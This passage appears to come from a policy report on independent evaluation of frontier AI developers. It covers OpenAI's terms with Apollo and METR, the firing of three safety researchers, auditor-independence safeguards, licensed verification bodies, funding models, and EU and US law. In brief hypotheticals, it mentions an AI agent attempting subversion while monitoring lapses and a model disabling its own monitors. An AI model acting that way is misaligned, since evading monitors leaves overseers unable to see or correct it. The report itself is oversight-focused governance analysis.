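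Apollo and OpenAI may still disagree about what is confidential, but these terms give Apollo more protection than METR had for its GPT-5.6 Sol report, which OpenAI had to approve.

### When OpenAI refuses an attestation

Under a separate rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it on the record or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

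For example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitors missed a tenth of all agent activity for two weeks in October. There are three possible outcomes:

- Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records. It can publish the finding without an attestation, though OpenAI may still request redactions.
- The records are incomplete, but OpenAI attests to the gap. Apollo can publish it as a fact that the company has confirmed.
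- The records are incomplete, and OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo cannot publish the engineer's statement, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and that this weakens its conclusions about internal use.

In the third case, readers learn to put less trust in a statement such as "we found no subversion during internal use", because an agent might have attempted subversion when nobody was monitoring it. They do not learn that the monitoring gap lasted two weeks or covered a tenth of the activity. They also cannot treat the refusal as confirmation of a gap, because the engineer may have been mistaken or OpenAI may have been unable to check. They learn more if Apollo can name the subject of the refused attestation than if it can only mention the refusal.

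There are good reasons for a rule like this. Employees sometimes misremember things or talk about systems they don't know well, and outsiders can later hold the company to a formal statement. But OpenAI could confirm flattering statements more readily than unflattering ones.

Suppose employees tell Apollo 20 things that it cannot verify, ten that reflect well on OpenAI and ten that reflect badly. If OpenAI attests to all ten favourable statements and four of the unfavourable ones, Apollo can use 14 statements, of which 71% are favourable, compared with half of what employees said. Apollo could correct much of this impression by reporting that OpenAI had refused to attest to six statements, especially if it could also say what they were about.

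### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

A request for attestation also reveals to OpenAI what someone has told Apollo. OpenAI can often guess who said it, because it keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

Employees may be particularly careful because of a dispute that began in early October, when OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) names them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

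Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months about OpenAI losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang did not attribute her own dismissal to contact with evaluators, but she warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

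OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that nobody was fired for raising safety concerns. To decide which account is right, outsiders would need to know what the employees shared and what permission they had.

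The dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say very little. The former employees warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, in which they asked the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI and METR signed an agreement the following month.

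### Does this count as employee-like access?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge to give assessors employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

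The lack of Slack access matters because evaluators can ask in interviews only about problems they already suspect. Messages between colleagues might reveal problems that nobody thought to mention and show what staff believed at the time.

Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessment team and chooses which of its employees the team can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine is not a disinterested critic, because its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, a suit OpenAI contests. But Apollo itself has published the grounds for withholding information.

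Another objection, from the newsletter thezvi, is that none of the four assessments addresses the main purpose of embedded evaluators, which is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Amodei said embedded evaluators were for this, and OpenAI's September document also asked assessors to check whether staff kept to the conditions of its safety cases. Apollo will test some of OpenAI's safety claims and Transluce will receive safety case documents, but neither assignment, as OpenAI describes it, includes a general check of whether the company follows its own practices.

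OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised METR's assignment as extremely narrow but considers the agreements reasonable if they are a first step.

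A company may also have reason to give these evaluators somewhat less access than employees, because they have a right to publish what they learn and employees normally don't. The company therefore takes a greater risk with every document it shows an evaluator. That risk can justify withholding unrelated trade secrets. It is a weaker reason to keep evaluators away from most of the staff, since OpenAI can already redact confidential information and controls what Apollo may publish from conversations.

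As written, Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the September pledges. Outsiders can't yet judge how well it works, because the terms contain little about how often Anthropic will refuse a request or how narrowly it will define its redactions.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and how many are there?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, even when the evaluator refuses payment. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

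This does not mean the companies have picked lenient evaluators. Apollo has published unwelcome findings about both companies, and even thezvi, which criticises the terms, describes the four organisations as good choices. Few groups have the necessary skills and security. But a developer that is free to choose again next year can drop an evaluator whose reports it dislikes, without redacting any of them.

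Evaluators' teams are small for the work. The six METR employees at Anthropic are probably more than a tenth of METR's staff, and METR needs other employees for OpenAI. Companies make this shortage worse when they require an evaluator to use a separate team for each client.

More access does not help much without enough people to use it. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An evaluator in that position may miss something important even with permission to read everything.

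### What evaluators want from these arrangements

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would make it harder for a company to trace a remark to an employee. The approved list at OpenAI and an escort in the building both make tracing remarks easier.

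METR's proposals for examining a model's behaviour are more demanding. METR wants evaluators who run independent experiments to have, ideally, the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee who studies similar questions. After an incident, it wants investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study whether training encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI has agreed to parts of this for one training run.

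Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose fuller terms. Evaluators should receive any information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Assessments should run continuously, because a company can change its models and monitoring within weeks. The evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.

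Charnock and colleagues also recommend some of the restrictions that evaluators find inconvenient. They suggest that developers can protect trade secrets by supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off site, and requiring a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not take certain other jobs. OpenAI's protocols include them too. A long cooling-off period could seriously harm an evaluator's job prospects, because it may rule out the employers who most want their skills.

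OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths, so they do not meet the recommendation for continuous work. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews for now if the evaluators can return after a serious incident and stay longer when they need to. Six weeks may be long enough to judge a set of tests, but a developer can replace those tests soon after the team leaves.

Publishing every few months is also too slow for an emergency. If Apollo discovered in its second week that a model was disabling its monitors, the public might not hear about it until the first report. Charnock and colleagues therefore want one senior employee to be formally accountable for responding to findings. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also have to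 publish which recommendations it plans to adopt and report on its progress.

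## Which rules could make evaluators independent?

In autumn 2026, evaluators negotiated terms separately with each developer, and the developer could always refuse. Common rules would settle some of these terms in advance. Evaluators have written a standard for themselves, researchers have proposed licences and shared funds, and a few legislatures have passed laws.

### The evaluators' own standard

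Evaluation organisations set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, with founding members including METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND. The forum's published standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

AEF-1 covers access, resources, autonomy and transparency. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model their own questions, and should ideally see its internals. They need enough time and computing power to follow up on what they find. They must also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

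The standard does not forbid developers from paying their evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rules out pay that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or has an immediate family member who does, should step aside.

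A contracted evaluator can therefore meet AEF-1 in full. SecureBio, which helped write it, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and assesses others' models for free. It states in every public report whether the company paid. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also keeps some test questions to itself and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

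These rules cover SecureBio's model assessments. They may not cover its current work for Anthropic, which is a review of one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes about that review. If the rules don't cover such work, a developer that disliked them could avoid them by asking evaluators for something other than a model assessment.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that AEF-1 also assumes the evaluator already has access. The standard gives an evaluator good reasons to turn down a bad contract, but it cannot make a developer offer a better one. If a less strict evaluator accepts the contract, the developer still gets its outside evaluation.

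### Safeguards from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules, many of them borrowed from financial auditing. The paper has more than 40 authors, including some at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became common. The table lists the paper's main safeguards. Its last column is an inference from how contracted evaluators work today.

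| Safeguard | What it requires | Could a contracted evaluator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on equity | The lead auditor owns no shares directly in the developer, and other team members disclose theirs | Yes |
| Limits on client revenue | No single client provides a large share of the firm's income | Only with many clients |
| Limits on non-audit services | The firm keeps audits strictly separate from consulting and similar work | Yes, if it gives up some sales |
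| Cooling-off periods | People wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the other way | Yes, but it will find hiring harder |
| Conflict register | The public can look up auditors' financial stakes and affiliations | Yes, if its contracts allow disclosure |

A limit on the share of revenue from any one client is hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Suppose five developers each pay an evaluator $1 million a year, so that each provides 20% of its fees. The evaluator would need about $1.7 million in fees from other clients to bring each developer's share down to 15%, and $5 million to bring it down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve companies that aren't frontier developers.

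Limits on revenue and on other services would address different problems. Anthropic's fee is probably a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, so Faculty, Accenture's AI business, could meet the revenue limit if it applied to the whole group. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be much harder to reconcile with a limit on other services. That limit could also stop Goodfire from auditing models that it helps OpenAI repair, or Apollo from selling monitoring software to a developer whose model it audits.

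METR would easily meet most of these conditions because it doesn't charge developers, and the free tokens it receives would not break any of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have plenty of computing power, which they list under access, alongside documents and technical support. This makes sense for a single audit, since the developer would otherwise be charging the auditor to inspect it. Treating free tokens as access is less convincing for the general research that METR also does with them.

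Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI could repeat some audits to check their quality and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. In financial auditing, requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings has also improved results.

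The paper concedes that none of this is enough while the developer picks its auditor. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Licensed verification organisations

The most popular proposal among American lawmakers is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to check AI systems. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the nonprofit Fathom describes the version it promotes, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Companies that volunteer for verification get a mark of trust and more legal certainty.

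Supporters argue that governments understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Private verifiers could update their tests faster. They could also offer higher salaries than governments can, which would help them compete with AI companies for staff.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares independent verification organizations (IVOs) with the outside checks on aircraft, new drugs and company accounts. The comparison supports outside checks in general better than it supports IVOs, because US government agencies have the final say on aircraft and drugs. Company accounts are the closest match, since companies pay private firms to check them.

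*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished, objects that under the current proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier can then win customers by being lenient, even though competition is supposed to make verifiers better.

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could take them to another. Government recognition of the agencies, which IVOs would also have, did not prevent this. A licence protects the public only if somebody checks the licensed work and revokes the licence when the work is bad.

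Letting clients choose and pay their evaluators sometimes works. Tech Policy Press presents Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model for AI. German drivers choose and pay who carries out their compulsory car inspection. This probably works because the law specifies what the inspector must check, and a second inspector can easily retest the same brakes. According to Brundage and colleagues, there is no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI, so a lenient auditor has much more discretion than a car inspector.

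### A fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would keep licensed IVOs but take the choice away from developers. Chowdhury and Kalkar both work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and might seek a licence itself. Their proposal would work as follows:

1. A law makes developers pay a fee into a shared fund, based on how much evaluation their systems are likely to need.
2. A separate administrator, which neither developers nor IVOs help to govern, invites bids for each evaluation.
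3. Each IVO submits a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs.
4. A committee rejects plans that fall short on expertise, security or method. It compares prices only among those that remain.
5. The developer can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications, but it cannot pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays in stages as the IVO completes agreed steps, whatever the IVO concludes.

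The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward or punish an IVO for them. Part of the fund would be set aside for retests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. IVOs would not earn more for finding more faults, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

Each part has precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their trials since 1992, and listed companies pay for the PCAOB. Meta voluntarily put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the first six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts. The board still relies on Meta for the next instalment.

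A small levy on AI sales could raise a lot of money. For example, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion in annual sales would raise $100 million a year, somewhat more than the £66 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

This proposal comes closest to the system that worked in the Gujarat experiment. One difference is that the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors at random, while here a committee would choose them. A committee can match an IVO to the job, for instance by sending a biology specialist to test a biology model, but it can also develop favourites. The fund would be the main customer for many IVOs, so they might design their bids around what the committee likes. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with fixed terms, published rules and rotation among qualified bidders.

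### Government money

A government can also pay evaluators directly, through grants, contracts or an institute of its own. Evaluators would then not depend on developers' fees, but they would still need the developer's consent, or a law requiring access, to see an unreleased model.

Public funding also depends on politics. The British and American institutes both had their missions narrowed in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect even the body that licenses IVOs from political shifts, budget restrictions and government salary caps. They mention the Health Effects Institute as a possible compromise. The US government and car makers fund its research on air pollution, but its committees choose and review projects independently of them.

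### Insurers who bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to want an accurate evaluation of a developer's risks. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural customers for audits. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that would benefit from this. Kahn reported that the same firm helps fund Brundage's organisation, AVERI.

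Insurers care only about losses they have to cover. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion, and its policy pays up to $1 billion per event.

| Event (invented figures) | Expected yearly damage | Expected yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million accident | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |

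The catastrophe accounts for 95% of the expected damage but only 17% of the insurer's expected cost, so the insurer would want evaluators to spend most of their time on ordinary accidents. It would also have little interest in harms for which nobody can successfully sue. A much higher coverage limit would help, if any insurer were willing to offer one.

Insurers are currently pulling back from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they cannot see which models their customers use, how customers manage them, or whether promised safeguards exist. CSIS points to cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Cyber insurers priced the risk but did little to reduce it. If the same happens with AI, independent evaluators will have to exist before insurers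 can do much to fund them.

The table compares the four ways of paying. The entries for insurance are partly an inference from how insurers work in other fields.

| Source of money | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who sets the scope? | Who approves publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees with safeguards | The developer | The developer, by contract | The auditor, within an agreed assignment | The auditor, subject to redactions and arbitration |
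| Pooled fund | All developers, through a compulsory fee | The law, with an arbitrator for disputes | Lawmakers choose the risks; the IVO plans the tests | Published rules; developers have no veto |
| Government grants or contracts | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law requires access | The government or the evaluator | Depends on the contract |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The developer, in exchange for cover | The insurer | The insurer and the developer |

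A weakness of the insurance model is that insurers may not publish their evaluations. An insurer that has paid for a good evaluation has no reason to share it with competitors, so the public might learn only that the developer is insured.

### Access and publication under a licensing system

An evaluator paid from a fund still needs access to evidence. Under the proposal from Kalkar and colleagues, the IVO lists the evidence it needs in its plan, and the licensing body judges whether the request is reasonable. If the developer refuses, it must suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator then makes a binding decision. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act already lets large online platforms propose other data when researchers request access.

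Developers might still withhold evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let the IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding it. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to be able to draw negative conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors can. For example, if a developer refused without justification to show its records of a training run, an IVO would report that it could not assess the run, while an auditor under Brundage and colleagues' rule could assume that the records were unfavorable.

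Both papers' proposals may give the public less information than some voluntary evaluations do today. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the developer and the licensing body. The public would get a short statement of each evaluation's overall result and its limitations, along with general lessons from many evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. METR's recent reports explain its methods and disagreements in far more detail. A sensible rule would require at least the short statement and let evaluators publish anything else that isn't confidential.

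The two papers differ more on scope. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on frontier companies, although their list of risks includes self-harm and addiction to AI. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should also check AI where people use it, such as in a school tutoring program. They worry that current laws adopt the developers' own priorities. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

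### What the law requires in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluations, including after a model's release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues.

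The Code's duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. This is realistic given how few there are, but it also gives a reluctant developer an excuse. Because the developer does the searching, the Code leaves the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators largely unsolved.

The AI Act separately lets the European Commission evaluate models and appoint independent experts to do it. The developer does not choose the evaluator or decide whether to admit it. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed more detailed draft rules, which would cover a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the company gives its employees. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar commitment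 to evaluators in September 2026, but it was voluntary.

Few other countries have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and found that 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Most of the independent checks come from older rules on banking and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, the central bank's guidance calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year.

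### What the law requires in the United States

American states passed several laws on outside evaluation in 2026. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the laws as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an evaluation? | What it says about evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | They must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
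| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | IVOs must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | No | The state can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | No | IVOs must be independent of the AI industry and can lose their licence |
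| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs |

Illinois's law has the strongest requirement of those enacted because it is the only one that makes evaluation compulsory. Its effect will depend on what "financially independent" means. If an audit fee counts as a financial tie, developers cannot pay their auditors directly, and someone must set up another source of funding before 2028. If only shares and other business with the developer count, a contracted evaluator can do the audit. The audits deal with catastrophic risks, so they will not cover bias or data workers' conditions.

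California's SB 813 regulates evaluators but leaves demand for them to the market. Organisations that want the IVO title must get it from the state's Government Operations Agency by 2028. Kalkar and colleagues describe SB 813 as law, but an AI Frontiers essay reports that the bill failed. The essay may refer to an earlier version, because the bill it describes would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and the law that Kalkar and colleagues describe works differently.

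A company that passes verification in Connecticut can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to pay for verification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient verifier. The state can limit this risk by approving only five verifiers and watching them closely.

The FRONTIER AI Act, which Congress had not passed as of October 2026, would have the widest reach. It replaced a June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which CAISI, the government's own testing centre, would have licensed the IVOs. That draft would also have overridden some state AI laws and protected IVOs from lawsuits unless they deliberately did wrong. Under the current bill, according to AI Frontiers, developers would hire their own IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. Having to satisfy a government office as well as a client might discourage the most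 obvious leniency, but the developer would still choose its IVO.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, and warn that it could weaken the idea of independent verification. On this reading, the developer keeps control of payment, access, scope and publication.

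Illinois can require audits of unwilling developers, while the accord is voluntary. But the accord took effect when the companies signed it, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Until then, a company could honour the accord by hiring an evaluator either on AEF-1 terms or on terms that let the company edit the report, and readers will have to check each contract to know which.

### Too few qualified evaluators

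Strict rules could exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full-time at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees cannot easily sell their shares at short notice while the company is private.

The wording of the rule therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator with 40 technical staff wants to audit developer A. Fourteen of the staff own shares in A or left it recently, and another 12 have similar ties only to other developers.

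| Rule (invented figures) | Staff who can work on the audit of A |
|---|---|
| Nobody with ties to A can lead the audit | 40, of whom 26 can lead it |
| Nobody with ties to A can take part | 26 |
| Nobody with ties to any developer can take part | 14 |

Brundage and colleagues prefer something like the first rule for equity. They would also let recent employees work on narrow technical tasks as subcontractors if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. They recognise that a lead auditor could then act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Excluding people with ties to any developer would be the simplest rule to enforce, but this evaluator would lose almost two thirds of its staff, including those who know best where a developer might hide a problem.

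Financial rules do not cover friendships and shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies. People who trained together and hold similar views of AI's risks may overlook the same faults, even if none of them owns stock in those companies. Hiring evaluators from other fields would help, as would occasionally giving the same evaluation to two very different teams.

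Universities are the most obvious source of new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Some will later want jobs at AI companies, so cooling-off rules would need to cover them too.

Evaluators may also fear lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a critical audit could sue the auditor, which is usually much smaller. Some auditors might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when a system causes harm.

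Lawmakers can make the shortage worse by acting too quickly. If every frontier developer needs an audit in the same year, the few qualified firms will be overbooked, and developers will turn to firms that produce superficial reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements in stages, as reliable test methods become available. At first, the licensing body would check only what it can already judge, such as an organisation's expertise and quality controls. It would license each IVO for particular kinds of work, so a firm licensed to assess an AI classroom tutor would not automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking abilities.
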